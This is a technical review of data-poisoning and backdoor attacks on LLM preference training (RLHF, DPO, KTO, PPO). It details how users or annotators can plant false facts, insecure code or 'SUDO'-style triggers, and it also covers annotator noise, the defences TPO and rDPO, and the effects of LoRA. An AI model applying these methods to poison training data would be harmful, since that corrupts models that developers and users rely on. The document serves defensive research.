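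Separate prompts would not defend against an attack without a trigger, such as one that rewards brand mentions or long answers. A natural trigger, such as a question that begins with "How", would turn up in almost any prompt set. If developers took their reinforcement learning prompts from user conversations, an attacker could also add an artificial trigger to those prompts just by using the chatbot.

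### Asking for a reply and then rating it

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues study an attack by an ordinary user, who has even less access than an annotator and can only write prompts and rate the replies with a thumbs up or down. Developers do train on such ratings, as OpenAI disclosed after a 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic.

The user words a request so that the model gives the attacker's reply about half the time and an ordinary reply otherwise, then gives a thumbs up to the attacker's reply and a thumbs down to the ordinary one. Hillel and colleagues wanted the attacker's reply to be common enough to obtain but not certain, since training has little room to raise a probability that is already close to 100%. They also wanted the request to resemble the question they hoped to influence, so that the effect would carry over to it.

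Such requests largely solve the problem of having too few planted replies to reward. GPT-5 gave the planted reply 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% of the time, and Zephyr-7B, the model used for the main training experiments, 68% of the time. At a rate of 45%, about 70% of two-reply comparisons would contain the planted reply, and a user rating single replies would need only two or three attempts to get one. But these tests used false facts, fake news and insecure code. The method might work much less well for content that a safety-trained model refuses to write under any instructions.

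Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples. Ten percent were poisoned, and the rest came from UltraFeedback. They first tested multiple-choice questions with one true and one planted answer:

- **Fictional animal.** The model chose the planted answer 5% of the time before the attack and 51% after it. Adding the target question to the user's request raised this to 65%.
- **False financial news.** The rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.
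- **Insecure code.** The model chose code with a disabled security check 53% of the time after training.

Scores on a general knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so an ordinary capability test would probably not reveal the attack.

Open-ended questions gave mixed results. The model wrote the insecure code in 60% of programming tasks, but it didn't repeat the fictional facts or fake news, even with 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, planted content appeared in 16% of replies. When the researchers instead put the false claims directly into the training data as answers to ordinary questions, poisoning 10% of 2,000 examples was enough to make the model repeat the claims in 93% of open-ended replies. Users can therefore get the model to produce the text they want to reward, but it may learn to repeat that text mainly in response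 to similar requests.

Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. However, UltraFeedback contains almost nothing about the planted headlines, so the clean data did little to counteract them.

The multiple-choice figures don't support their description of the DPO result as comparable to the KTO one. With DPO, they report an 11% rate of planted answers "relative to" the original model, which could mean a final rate of 11% or a rise of 11 points. Either is far below the 51–65% for KTO on the same data. The 5% rate in open-ended replies is harder to compare, since KTO had no clear effect on that test at the same data size. The replication shows that the attack can have some effect under DPO, but not that DPO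 is as vulnerable as KTO.

It is also unclear how much of the training data came from the model. Hillel and colleagues say the model always writes the replies and the attacker only rates them, but their appendix describes a script that built the training set from stored replies and assigned the labels. This may matter little for the false facts, because the request already contains the sentence the model is meant to repeat. It could matter more for code, where the model has to write the rest of the program.

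### Whether repeated rounds strengthen a small shift

Suppose each round starts from the previous round's policy and uses it as the new reference model. If the poisoned behaviour keeps the same reward advantage $\Delta$, its odds at the optimum after $k$ rounds are

$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = e^{k\Delta/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Running $k$ rounds has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $k$. In the padlock example, with a reward gap of 0.5 and $\beta = 0.5$, one round raises the share of harmful replies from 2% to 5%. Three rounds raise it to 29%, and six to 89%. A test after the first round could therefore badly underestimate the final effect.

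The documented pipelines differ somewhat from this. Anthropic trained a new model in each iteration, Meta started each RLHF version of Llama 2 from the base model, and each round of Llama 3 fine-tuned the pretrained model again. Changes to the policy's weights therefore didn't simply accumulate from one round to the next, and a poisoned preference could carry over only through the data or the reward model.

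Developers often reused old preference data. Anthropic mixed new comparisons with existing ones, and Meta trained each Llama 3 reward model on all the preference data available at the time. A false label from the first round could therefore influence every later reward model. DPO for Llama 3 used only the latest batches, so the same label would soon stop affecting that stage directly. It could still affect the model that DPO started from, because that model was trained on SFT data partly selected by the reward model.

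Llama 2's best-of-N training shows why developers might also keep old replies. Up to the third RLHF version, Meta trained each version only on samples from the one before it. The third version was worse than earlier ones at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems, so Meta began to include the best samples from all earlier rounds. This reduced forgetting, but if a reward model had been poisoned, the replies it selected would also have stayed in the training data.

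New comparisons can counteract the poison if honest annotators notice the behaviour and dislike it. Suppose 1% of annotators always prefer a reply with an irrelevant mention of Coca-Cola, and the others prefer it only 10% of the time. The reply with the mention then wins about 11% of comparisons against one without it, and a reward model trained on those comparisons scores it about 2.1 lower. If honest annotators are indifferent, the reply with the mention wins 50.5% of the time and scores about 0.02 higher. The new comparisons then don't correct the preference, and a low $\beta$ could turn even this small advantage into a large shift.

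A backdoor is harder to correct because honest annotators don't use the trigger, so they never see the harmful reply. Insecure code could also go uncorrected, since a user who doesn't notice a missing security check might give a thumbs up to a program that runs.

The available experiments don't test these predictions. Baumgärtner and colleagues ran repeated rounds, but with a fixed reward model and no new human labels, and Hillel and colleagues trained each model once. Researchers could run a cheap first test by using a clean reward model in place of honest annotators. They could poison a small share of its labels in the first round, collect new labels on the policy's replies in each later round, and compare the result with a run that reused the original dataset. Testing a visible behaviour and a hidden trigger separately would show whether new labels can correct each one.

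### What research on fresh training data implies

Researchers have mostly studied whether fresh training data makes models better, not whether it makes them easier to poison. Bai and colleagues compared two 52B policies trained with the same settings and the same amount of helpfulness data, about 44,000 comparisons. The first used comparisons from the model without RLHF, and the second used an equal mixture of comparisons from that model, best-of-N models and RLHF models. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy, even though it had no more data than the first.

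If honest labels on fresh replies have more effect on the policy, false labels may too. The experiments with old replies could then underestimate the effect of each poisoned pair. But an attacker who depends on the model's own replies would also have fewer useful pairs to label. Bai and colleagues didn't test poisoned data, so we can't tell from their result which effect would be larger.

Their other results suggest that a policy can still learn from old or mismatched comparisons. Reward models trained almost entirely on the 52B model's replies improved policies more than fifty times smaller. A poisoned preference could therefore also influence a policy whose own replies differ greatly from the compared ones, as it did in Rando and Tramèr's experiment with 5% of the data poisoned.

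Fresh replies may also do little without informative labels. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a vision-language model on pairs chosen from 32 of its own replies to each prompt. Using the model's own replies was not enough, and the gains depended on feedback that judged them against criteria written for each prompt. This work didn't test poison either, but it suggests that a fair comparison between old and fresh data should use labels of the same quality. Otherwise, a poisoned preference might seem to transfer better from fresh data only because the labels were more precise.

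## Ordinary annotator disagreement in public preference datasets

Preference labels contain many contradictions even without an attack, because careful people often choose different replies from the same pair. In a dataset with one label per pair, a flipped label looks the same as a sincere minority opinion. Disagreement in public datasets may therefore hide the effect of random flips, which could be larger for a developer with cleaner labels. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already tolerates honest disagreement.

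### How often annotators agree

Agreement figures mean little unless the reader knows whose labels were compared. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic compared its researchers' labels with those of its crowdworkers on about 320 pairs. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues compared the labels of OpenAI's labellers with one another.

The table adds results from *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why annotators disagree. It also includes *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which asked people to directly compare replies that earlier annotators had scored separately. Three rows give Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They use a version that penalises large disagreements most, so their values aren't comparable with the percentages.

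| Dataset | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |
| InstructGPT | Screened training labellers with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened labellers with each other | 77.3% |
| TaP, 300 samples | Human annotators with each other | Nearly 80% |
| TaP, 300 samples | Language models with each other | Over 90% |
| MultiPref | Human annotators with each other | Kappa 0.268 |
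| HelpSteer2 | Human annotators with each other | Kappa 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, raw labels | Human annotators with each other | Kappa 0.489 |

The HH-RLHF figure may be too low for the dataset as a whole. Anthropic suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because its reward model was several points less accurate on the sample than on the full test set.

Screening doesn't guarantee agreement either. OpenAI's unscreened labellers agreed with each other more often than those who had passed its test.

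Filtering the data can have a larger effect on agreement. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotator disagreement left 22% of samples with no overall preference. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels and rose after filtering to above 0.791, the kappa for HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores. A commercial developer could therefore train on much cleaner data than its annotators' raw agreement suggests.

### Careless errors and real differences of opinion

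The cause of disagreement matters because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, while a shared opinion pushes the model in one direction. If 5% of annotators sincerely preferred longer answers, their labels would look much like the ones Wang and colleagues flipped to make a model write more.

Some disagreement comes from individual annotators rating inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared pairs of similar prompts rated by the same annotator and counted scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in PluriHarms. Differences in values between people can't explain these conflicts, but some may be reasonable because similar prompts aren't identical.

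Other disagreements look more like differences of opinion. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators took opposite sides on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even when it excluded cases where everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that such differences reflect the variety of human values and that datasets should preserve them, but concedes that separating them from mistakes is hard in practice.

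Whether a minority label counts as an error also depends on what the developer wants from annotators. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classifies this as treating labels as evidence, rather than as a way to extend the designers' judgement. If annotators are meant to apply the designers' standard, a label that departs from it is a mistake, even if it is sincere.

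There appears to be no large re-annotation of HH-RLHF from 2025 or 2026. The closest check is in *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), for which three annotators reviewed 50 examples from a filtered part of the dataset and judged over 40% of the chosen answers factually wrong. With so few examples, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. A factually wrong answer can also be the better of the two, so this figure isn't a rate of mislabelled pairs.

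*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have several labels per pair, to jointly estimate the correct label and each annotator's reliability. It reports that weighting the data by these estimates improves alignment, but cautions that larger models may cope better with noise and still not resolve systematic conflicts between annotators.

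Even careless errors may not be independent. OpenAI asked its labellers to rank four to nine replies at once. A ranking of nine replies produces 36 preference pairs, so reversing it would put 36 false labels on a single prompt. At one stage of Anthropic's data collection, about 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the data, an average of 4% each. One person's habits could therefore affect almost as large a share of the labels as Rando and Tramèr's attacker needed to change.

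### How noise hides random flips

Suppose a share $d$ of labels goes against the majority view, and an attacker flips a random share $f$ of all labels. Some flips turn majority labels into minority ones, and others do the reverse. The new share is

$$d' = d(1-f) + (1-d)f = d + f(1-2d).$$

Flipping 5% of labels raises the disagreement rate from 30% to only 32% in a noisy dataset, but from 5% to 9.5% in a clean one. An ideal reward model's score gap is the log-odds of the majority label, $\ln\frac{1-d}{d}$, where $d$ is the disagreement rate. The flips therefore reduce the gap from 0.85 to 0.75 in the noisy dataset and from 2.94 to 2.25 in the clean one.

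The rate at which annotators disagree with the majority differs from the rate at which two annotators disagree with each other. If each annotator independently disagrees with the majority with probability $d$, two annotators agree with probability $(1-d)^2 + d^2$. The table applies this formula to several levels of agreement, assuming that every pair of replies is equally hard to judge.

| Agreement between two annotators | Minority labels before flips | Minority labels after 5% flips | Score gap before flips | Score gap after flips |
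|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 30% | 32% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 63% | 25% | 27% | 1.13 | 0.99 |
| 73% | 16% | 19% | 1.65 | 1.42 |
| 80% | 11% | 15% | 2.06 | 1.72 |
| 90.5% | 5% | 9.5% | 2.94 | 2.25 |

By this estimate, the example with 30% minority labels is somewhat noisier than HH-RLHF, and InstructGPT's data falls near the middle row. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) puts preference noise above 20% in many datasets. The example with 5% minority labels corresponds to the agreement among TaP's language models, although models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

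Noise also makes the flips harder to notice. If an auditor checked 2,200 labels against a perfect predictor of the majority view, the flips would lower the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 68% at 30% disagreement, and chance alone typically moves the result by about one point. At 5% disagreement, the flips would lower accuracy from 95% to 90.5%, a drop about ten times the typical chance variation.

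The flips reduce the score gap about seven times as much in the clean dataset as in the noisy one, but the clean dataset's remaining gap is still three times as large as the noisy one's. A developer with cleaner data could therefore measure a larger effect from the same poison and still have the safer model.

Some pairs can also be much easier to damage than the average disagreement suggests. Suppose annotators are evenly split on a quarter of the pairs and only 5% dissent on the rest. Average disagreement is about 16%, as in the middle row of the table. Based on that average, random flips would reduce the score gap by 0.23 on every pair, but they actually reduce it by 0.69 on the clear pairs and leave it unchanged on the split ones. If people rarely disagree about padlock instructions, the dataset's overall agreement is a poor guide to how poisoning would affect that prompt.

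### Does tolerance of noise explain tolerance of poison?

Rando and Tramèr's hypothesis is plausible for random flips without a trigger, because honest labels on similar prompts outnumber them. That reasoning doesn't apply to their "SUDO" attack, because triggered prompts have no honest labels to offset the flipped ones, and annotator disagreement about other prompts doesn't offset them either.

Their reward models also provide evidence against the hypothesis. In a PPO pipeline, the reward model is the part that learns from the comparisons, so a general tolerance of bad labels should appear there. Instead, small amounts of poisoned data corrupted the reward model while the policy stayed safe, so most of the resistance must arise later, during PPO.

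Noise could still contribute to that resistance by limiting how strongly the reward model favours harmful replies. Rando and Tramèr simulated an attacker by flipping labels that already contained annotators' mistakes. If 30% of the original labels favoured the more harmful reply, 30% of the flipped labels would favour the safer one, and an ideal reward model would score harmful replies only 0.85 higher after the trigger. A real attacker would read both replies and could pick the harmful one almost every time. If the attacker erred 5% of the time, the gap would be 2.94, about 3.5 times as large.

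In the simple model of PPO used earlier, the number of triggered prompts needed is inversely proportional to the reward gap. A threshold of 5% poison would therefore fall to about 1.4% if nothing else changed, but other things probably would. Some developers normalise rewards, which would remove part of the difference. Cleaner labels would also teach the policy to refuse more reliably, so PPO would have fewer harmful replies to reinforce. The calculation is a reason to test careful attackers, but it is not an estimate of the threshold they would face.

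### Do selected flips avoid ambiguous pairs?

The same reasoning may partly explain why flipping pairs with high DPO scores worked so well for Pathmanathan and colleagues. Selecting by score probably skips many pairs that people found hard to judge, though nobody has measured how much people disagreed about the selected pairs.

In the experiments, selecting which pairs to flip reduced the amount of poisoned data needed by a factor of four to eight. A rough calculation suggests that avoiding ambiguous pairs could account for much of that gain, but probably not all of it. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping 100 random pairs produces 75 labels that favour the harmful reply and 25 that favour the safe one, a net of 50 harmful labels. Flipping 100 unambiguous pairs gives a net of 100, so the attacker needs half as many flips. If the model instead has to detect a consistent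 pattern among contradictory labels, the number of flips required varies with the inverse square of the net share of harmful labels, so using unambiguous pairs reduces it by a factor of four.

One test of defences supports this explanation. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Mistral on data in which 5% of the pairs were poisoned, then removed the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss. This caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs selected by DPO score but few of those selected at random. A low loss means that the trained model fit the false label closely, so most of the pairs selected by DPO score were easy to learn once flipped.

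The small overlap between the pairs selected for different models shows that something specific to each model affects the ranking, since a ranking based only on how clear the pairs are to humans should be similar for every model. But it doesn't rule out a common preference for clear pairs, because each model could be choosing from a large pool of them. If a third of the dataset were clear, two models that each picked 212 of those 14,000 or so pairs at random would share only about 1.5% of their choices.

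Rando and Tramèr's attack on the most harmful conversations is harder to explain this way. Choosing pairs with the largest reward gap should also avoid ambiguity, yet the attack did no better than random flips at the lowest poison rates. Perhaps a few hundred extreme pairs taught the reward model to reverse its preferences only on extreme pairs, while the test set contained many ordinary ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured harmful text instead, which may have made such a reversal easier to detect. Applying both selection methods to the same pipeline would show whether this difference in measurement explains the conflicting results.

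### Experiments with controlled noise

Real datasets can't show how much disagreement would have existed without the poison. *TPO* avoids this problem by generating its own labels. Its poisoning experiment starts with short social-media texts about emotions. A language model writes eight continuations of each text's first four tokens, and a reward function scores them, favouring fear and giving some weight to anger. The highest- and lowest-scoring continuations form a preference pair, unless their scores are almost equal.

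The researchers then flipped between 10% and 40% of the training pairs, either at random or starting with the pairs that had the largest score gaps. They trained a 1B Llama 3.2 model and measured how accurately it ranked clean test pairs. Every training method became less accurate as the poison rate rose. rDPO, which corrects for an assumed rate of random errors, did best when the flips were random. When the flips started with the largest score gaps, Dr.DPO did well at low poison rates and TPO did best at higher ones.

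The change in ranking suggests that flipping large-gap pairs does more than add random noise. Ambiguity in human judgments can't explain the change, because a fixed function supplied every original label. The size of the gap may therefore matter in itself, as the analysis of log-linear DPO policies also suggested.

TPO's defence has a close connection with ordinary disagreement. For a preference margin $m$, the part that deals with unreliable labels changes the DPO loss to

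$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho\max(m,0).$$

For $0 < \rho < \tfrac{1}{2}$, this loss is lowest at $m = \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.05$, $m$ is 2.94, the same as the score gap in a dataset with 5% disagreement. The two match because, for positive margins, the new loss equals the average DPO loss after flipping a share $\rho$ of labels. The method in effect adds artificial disagreement to every label, so no single pair can push the margin up without limit.

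Against a backdoor, the penalty would limit how strongly the policy preferred the harmful reply after the trigger, but the false label would still determine which reply it preferred. Correcting for random label errors seems to have a similar weakness, since rDPO gave little protection against Fu and colleagues' triggered attack.

Several features of the TPO experiment limit what it can predict about production. It uses no trigger, and its lowest poison rate is twice the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed for PPO. The researchers also chose each method's robustness setting using clean validation pairs, which a developer with a poisoned dataset may not have.

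### Controls a poisoning study needs

Separating poisoning from ordinary noise requires comparing every selected attack with a random attack that flips the same number of labels in the same kinds of pairs. If the selected pairs all contain a safe and a harmful reply, the random control's pairs should too. Wang and colleagues partly did this in their experiment on answer length. Without such matching, a selected attack may look sophisticated only because many of the random flips fell on pairs with no clear difference.

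Repeated labels would show which pairs are ambiguous. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five independent annotators for every sample, and drew on more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. With such data, researchers could compare the effects of flipping unanimous pairs, split pairs and pairs with high DPO scores. If flipping high-scoring pairs still worked better than flipping random ones among the unanimous pairs, ambiguity couldn't be the whole explanation. A jailbreak experiment would need repeated labels on safety prompts.

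Publishing each annotator's labels under a stable identifier would help separate isolated mistakes from one person's consistent preferences. MultiPref includes these identifiers, but HelpSteer2 doesn't. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* therefore had to group HelpSteer2's labels by their position in the list of annotations, which may have made its reliability estimates less precise.

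Studies should also report results separately for test pairs with unanimous labels. On the ordinary HH-RLHF test set, even a complete reversal lowers a 7B reward model's accuracy only from about 73% to 27%, because many of the recorded labels are uncertain. Accuracy on unanimous pairs should start much higher and could drop further, so a partial reversal would be easier to detect.

Testing the noise-tolerance hypothesis requires another experiment. Researchers could start with pairs on which all annotators agreed, flip the labels on a fixed set of pairs containing the trigger, and randomly flip 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the remaining labels. In a second series, they would leave the remaining labels clean and add errors only to the triggered pairs. If noise in the other labels protects the policy, the backdoor should weaken in the first series. If the protection comes from mistakes in the simulated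 attacker's own labels, the backdoor should weaken mainly in the second series, and a careful attacker would need less poisoned data than the published thresholds suggest.

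## LoRA and full-parameter training

The main DPO poisoning studies used LoRA. The best-known PPO studies don't mention LoRA and probably trained every weight. A difference between the two groups' results could therefore come from the algorithm, from LoRA, or from both. A developer who trains every weight may also get different results than the DPO studies did with the same poisoned data.

### What LoRA trains

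A language model consists mostly of large matrices that multiply the numbers passing through it. LoRA keeps each original matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $A$ has $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$ has 4,096 rows and $r$ columns, where $r$ is the rank. $A$ compresses the 4,096 incoming numbers to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them back to 4,096. The constant $\alpha$ scales the update. Training usually starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so at first the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

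Full-parameter training of a $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix adjusts all 16,777,216 of its parameters. LoRA with rank 8 trains $2 \times 8 \times 4{,}096 = 65{,}536$ parameters, 1/256 as many.

Researchers use LoRA mainly because it needs much less memory than full training, which has to store gradients and optimizer state for every weight. Full training usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells access to model training. LoRA needs only slightly more hardware than running the model.

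### Which poisoning studies used it

The table gives the LoRA settings from three studies. The row for *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* describes its SFT runs. Its DPO runs also used LoRA, but the paper doesn't list their settings separately.

| Study | Stage | Rank | Alpha | Adapted matrices | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | SFT and DPO | 8 | 16 | Not stated | $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$ |
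| Fu and colleagues | SFT and DPO | 16 | 16 | Feed-forward layers only | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | SFT | 16 | Not stated | All linear layers | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |

None of the three studies includes a matching run with full training, and Fu and colleagues list this among their limitations.

Which layers LoRA adapts can matter as much as its rank. Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned more slowly when it adapted only the attention layers, which move information between words, than when it adapted the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. The difference remained when both versions trained about the same number of parameters. Adapting the feed-forward layers alone worked about as well as adapting everything, so Fu and colleagues' choice was reasonable. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention layers, and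 many later studies did so. If Pathmanathan and colleagues did the same, their DPO runs may have learned less from both clean and poisoned pairs than they would have with a better configuration.

### Two differences in one comparison

Pathmanathan and colleagues compare their DPO results, obtained with LoRA, with the PPO results of Rando and Tramèr. If the PPO runs used full-parameter training, the two studies differ in both algorithm and training method. Running DPO with full-parameter training and PPO with LoRA, on the same model and data, would separate these effects.

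The missing runs could change the conclusion about random poison, where a backdoor seemed to require poisoning about 4–5% of the data with either algorithm. If LoRA makes backdoors harder to learn, DPO might need only, say, 3% with full-parameter training, which would make it the less robust algorithm. If LoRA makes them easier to learn, DPO is more robust than the published results suggest.

Pathmanathan and colleagues describe LoRA as their general fine-tuning method, so they may have used it for both PPO and DPO in their direct comparison. That would remove the confound, but they ran the comparison with 10% of the data poisoned, a level at which both attacks were already strong.

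The PPO runs by Sanderson and colleagues used LoRA, but they also differed from those of Rando and Tramèr in several other ways, so comparing the two sets of runs doesn't isolate the effect of LoRA either.

### Can a backdoor fit in a small adapter?

A small adapter might resist a backdoor because it has little room to store one. But a backdoor can be very simple. With a rank of 1, $A$ is a single row $a^\top$ and $B$ is a single column $b$, so the adapter adds

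$$\alpha\, b\,(a^\top x)$$

to the matrix's output for an input $x$. If $a^\top x$ is large when "SUDO" is present and close to zero otherwise, this update can push the model towards compliance after the trigger and leave other prompts almost unchanged. A rank-8 adapter has room for eight such updates in every matrix it adapts.

The adapter's capacity is unlikely to limit how well LoRA learns poisoned preferences. If Pathmanathan and colleagues had adapted only two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, they would have trained about 4.2 million parameters. Recording which reply won in each of the dataset's 42,537 pairs takes at most one bit per pair, so the adapter would have had about a hundred parameters for every bit. A rule based on a trigger takes far less information to store than the full list of labels.

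Experiments show that small adapters can learn backdoors. Fu and colleagues planted a near-perfect "SUDO" backdoor using rank-16 adapters. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 100 poisoned SFT examples out of 10,000 were enough to make a 3B model label at least 99% of new, non-negative texts about AI as negative.

The DPO adapters in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* learned nearly all the poisoned rankings, so limited adapter capacity also can't explain why the models acted on the poisoned preference so inconsistently. LoRA could still have affected how well the preference generalized to new text, but only a full-parameter training run would show whether it did.

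### The theory of LoRA under attack

An adapter with enough capacity to represent a backdoor may still learn it slowly. In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that LoRA is more resistant to backdoors than full-parameter training but less resistant to random label flips.

The proposed explanation is based on how gradients from different examples interact. To learn a backdoor, a model must treat a text with the trigger differently from the same text without it. This is easier if the two texts produce gradients in nearly independent directions, because training on one then doesn't undo what the model learned from the other. LoRA offers fewer directions, so the gradients tend to overlap more.

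The same overlap should make random flips more harmful. A flipped label does the most damage when its gradient lies along the directions the model needs to fit clean examples. LoRA leaves fewer directions available, so the model is less able to fit the false label as an isolated exception.

LoRA may also tolerate random label flips better than full-parameter training does, because a small adapter can't memorise many individual mistakes. That protection would be weak if the adapter had a hundred parameters for every label.

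LoRA's theoretical resistance to poisoning may also come partly from smaller training steps. Liang and colleagues show that poisoned data changes a LoRA model less than one whose parameters are all trained, given the same loss, and they use the same mathematics to explain why LoRA needs a higher learning rate. Raising the learning rate could therefore remove some of this resistance. Their analysis also assumes infinitely wide networks, so it can suggest which method will be more robust but not by how much.

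### Direct comparisons

Liang and colleagues tested their predictions mainly on BERT-large, an older language model with about 340 million parameters, using six yes-or-no classification tasks. They used rank 8 LoRA, trained for up to 10,000 steps, and repeated each run with five random seeds. In the main backdoor attack, they added the string "[.*?]" to some training texts and changed those texts' labels to 1. They measured how often the model still gave the correct label when the string was added to test texts.

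LoRA was up to 30% better than full training on two of the tasks, and about the same on one. It also did better in four other attacks, but by very different amounts:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack, full training | Accuracy under attack, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several triggers combined | 82.9% | 89.1% |
| Poison with correct labels | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Trigger in the task instruction | 51.4% | 53.1% |
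| Trigger in the writing style | 75.3% | 85.5% |

The writing-style result is the clearest, because the ten-point gap is several times the variation between seeds. In the attack on the task instruction, both models did little better than guessing, so LoRA gave no useful protection. The gap for combined triggers is smaller than the variation between the fully trained runs.

Random label flips had the opposite effect, with LoRA losing more accuracy than full-parameter training. The difference was small on some tasks, such as sentiment classification, and grew as the share of flipped labels rose.

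Liang and colleagues also trained a 3B Llama 3.2 model to follow instructions, poisoning 2% of the SFT data so that a trigger would make the model give harmful answers. This setup is much closer to the jailbreak experiments. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Backdoor method | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 90.9% | 84.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| VPI | 86.9% | 84.8% |

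All three results favour LoRA, but only weakly. Each percentage matches a whole number of prompts out of 99, so the test probably used 99 prompts, and the gaps would then be six, four and two prompts. Chance could easily produce differences of that size between two models, and no repeated runs or learning rates are reported for this test.

The small gaps also don't show that LoRA has little effect on the amount of poison an attack needs. At 2% poison, every attack succeeded more than 84% of the time. Even if LoRA doubled the amount of poison needed for a backdoor to emerge, the results could be nearly the same at rates well above that threshold. A test at several lower poison rates would be more informative, but there appears to be no such test for DPO or PPO. Liang and colleagues left out the 8B Llama 3 model because full-parameter training wouldn't fit on a single GPU, which helps explain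 why comparisons with full-parameter training are rare.

### How a low learning rate can look like robustness

Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full-parameter training at many learning rates, in supervised training and in reinforcement learning on maths problems. LoRA matched full training when it adapted all the layers and had enough parameters for the data. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full training, and perhaps fifteen times in runs of fewer than about 100 steps. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, people often mistakenly keep their old learning rate when they switch from full training to LoRA.

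In a poisoning study, this mistake would look like resistance to the attack, because the model would learn less from all its data, including the poisoned pairs. Liang and colleagues avoided it in their main comparison by tuning both methods, using learning rates of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for LoRA and $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for full training.

The test of different LoRA ranks, from 4 to 512, is harder to interpret. Higher-rank runs were more robust to randomly flipped labels but more vulnerable to backdoors. However, the high-rank runs also used the lower learning rate, which may itself have reduced how much the model learned from the flipped labels. The learning rate is a less likely explanation for the backdoor result, because slower training should have made the trigger harder to learn too.

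The DPO studies differ even more in learning rate. Fu and colleagues used a rate 21 times that of Pathmanathan and colleagues. Both studies used optimisers that rescale gradients, so each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate. With standard starting values, the entries of $A$ are on the order of $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. At Pathmanathan and colleagues' rate, $B$ would need roughly a thousand steps to reach that size, more than a third of their first epoch, even if every step pushed it the same way. At the higher rate, it would need about 50 steps, ignoring the warm-up period.

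Until $B$ has grown, changes to $A$ have almost no effect on the model. A slow start could therefore be one reason the backdoors in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments grew stronger over several epochs, and a higher learning rate might have produced the same backdoors sooner. It isn't clear that their rate was too low, though, because DPO usually needs a lower learning rate than SFT, and they used the same value for both without reporting a sweep.

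For PPO, the choice between LoRA and full training may matter less. Thinking Machines found that even rank-1 adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning. They estimate that each sampled reply provides about one bit of information, because the policy receives a single reward at the end. By that estimate, one epoch of PPO on 42,537 prompts, with one reply each, would provide about 43,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8B model has about 3 million parameters. The estimate doesn't cover the pretraining text and KL penalty that Rando and Tramèr also used in their run. It also doesn't apply to the reward model, which learns from labelled pairs.

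### Removing a backdoor that is already there

LoRA may have a different effect from full-parameter training when developers try to train a backdoor out of a model. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA preserves more of a model's earlier ability than full training does, but also creates strong new directions in the weights that full training doesn't. Shrinking those directions after training restored much of the lost ability with little loss on the new task.

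If a backdoor behaves like other knowledge a model learned earlier, clean training with LoRA should preserve more of it than full-parameter training would. Sanderson and colleagues used LoRA in their clean PPO runs, which still suppressed a backdoor but may not have erased it. Full-parameter training from the same starting model would show whether LoRA makes a backdoor more likely to survive.

### Which way the error probably runs

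For backdoors, LoRA experiments probably understate the effect that the same data would have under full training. The classifier results, the theory and the small test on Llama all support this, and too low a learning rate in the LoRA runs would make them understate the effect further. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison 0.5% of the data, using selected pairs, but a smaller share may be enough when a developer trains every weight with DPO. This conclusion is tentative because all the direct comparisons used supervised training, and the result of the one on a chat model could be due to chance.

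For random flips without a trigger, the classifier results suggest that LoRA experiments instead overstate the damage. But Liang and colleagues note that LoRA's weakness to such flips may not be obvious when a model is much larger than its task requires, as a 7B model may be for learning to choose the safer of two replies.

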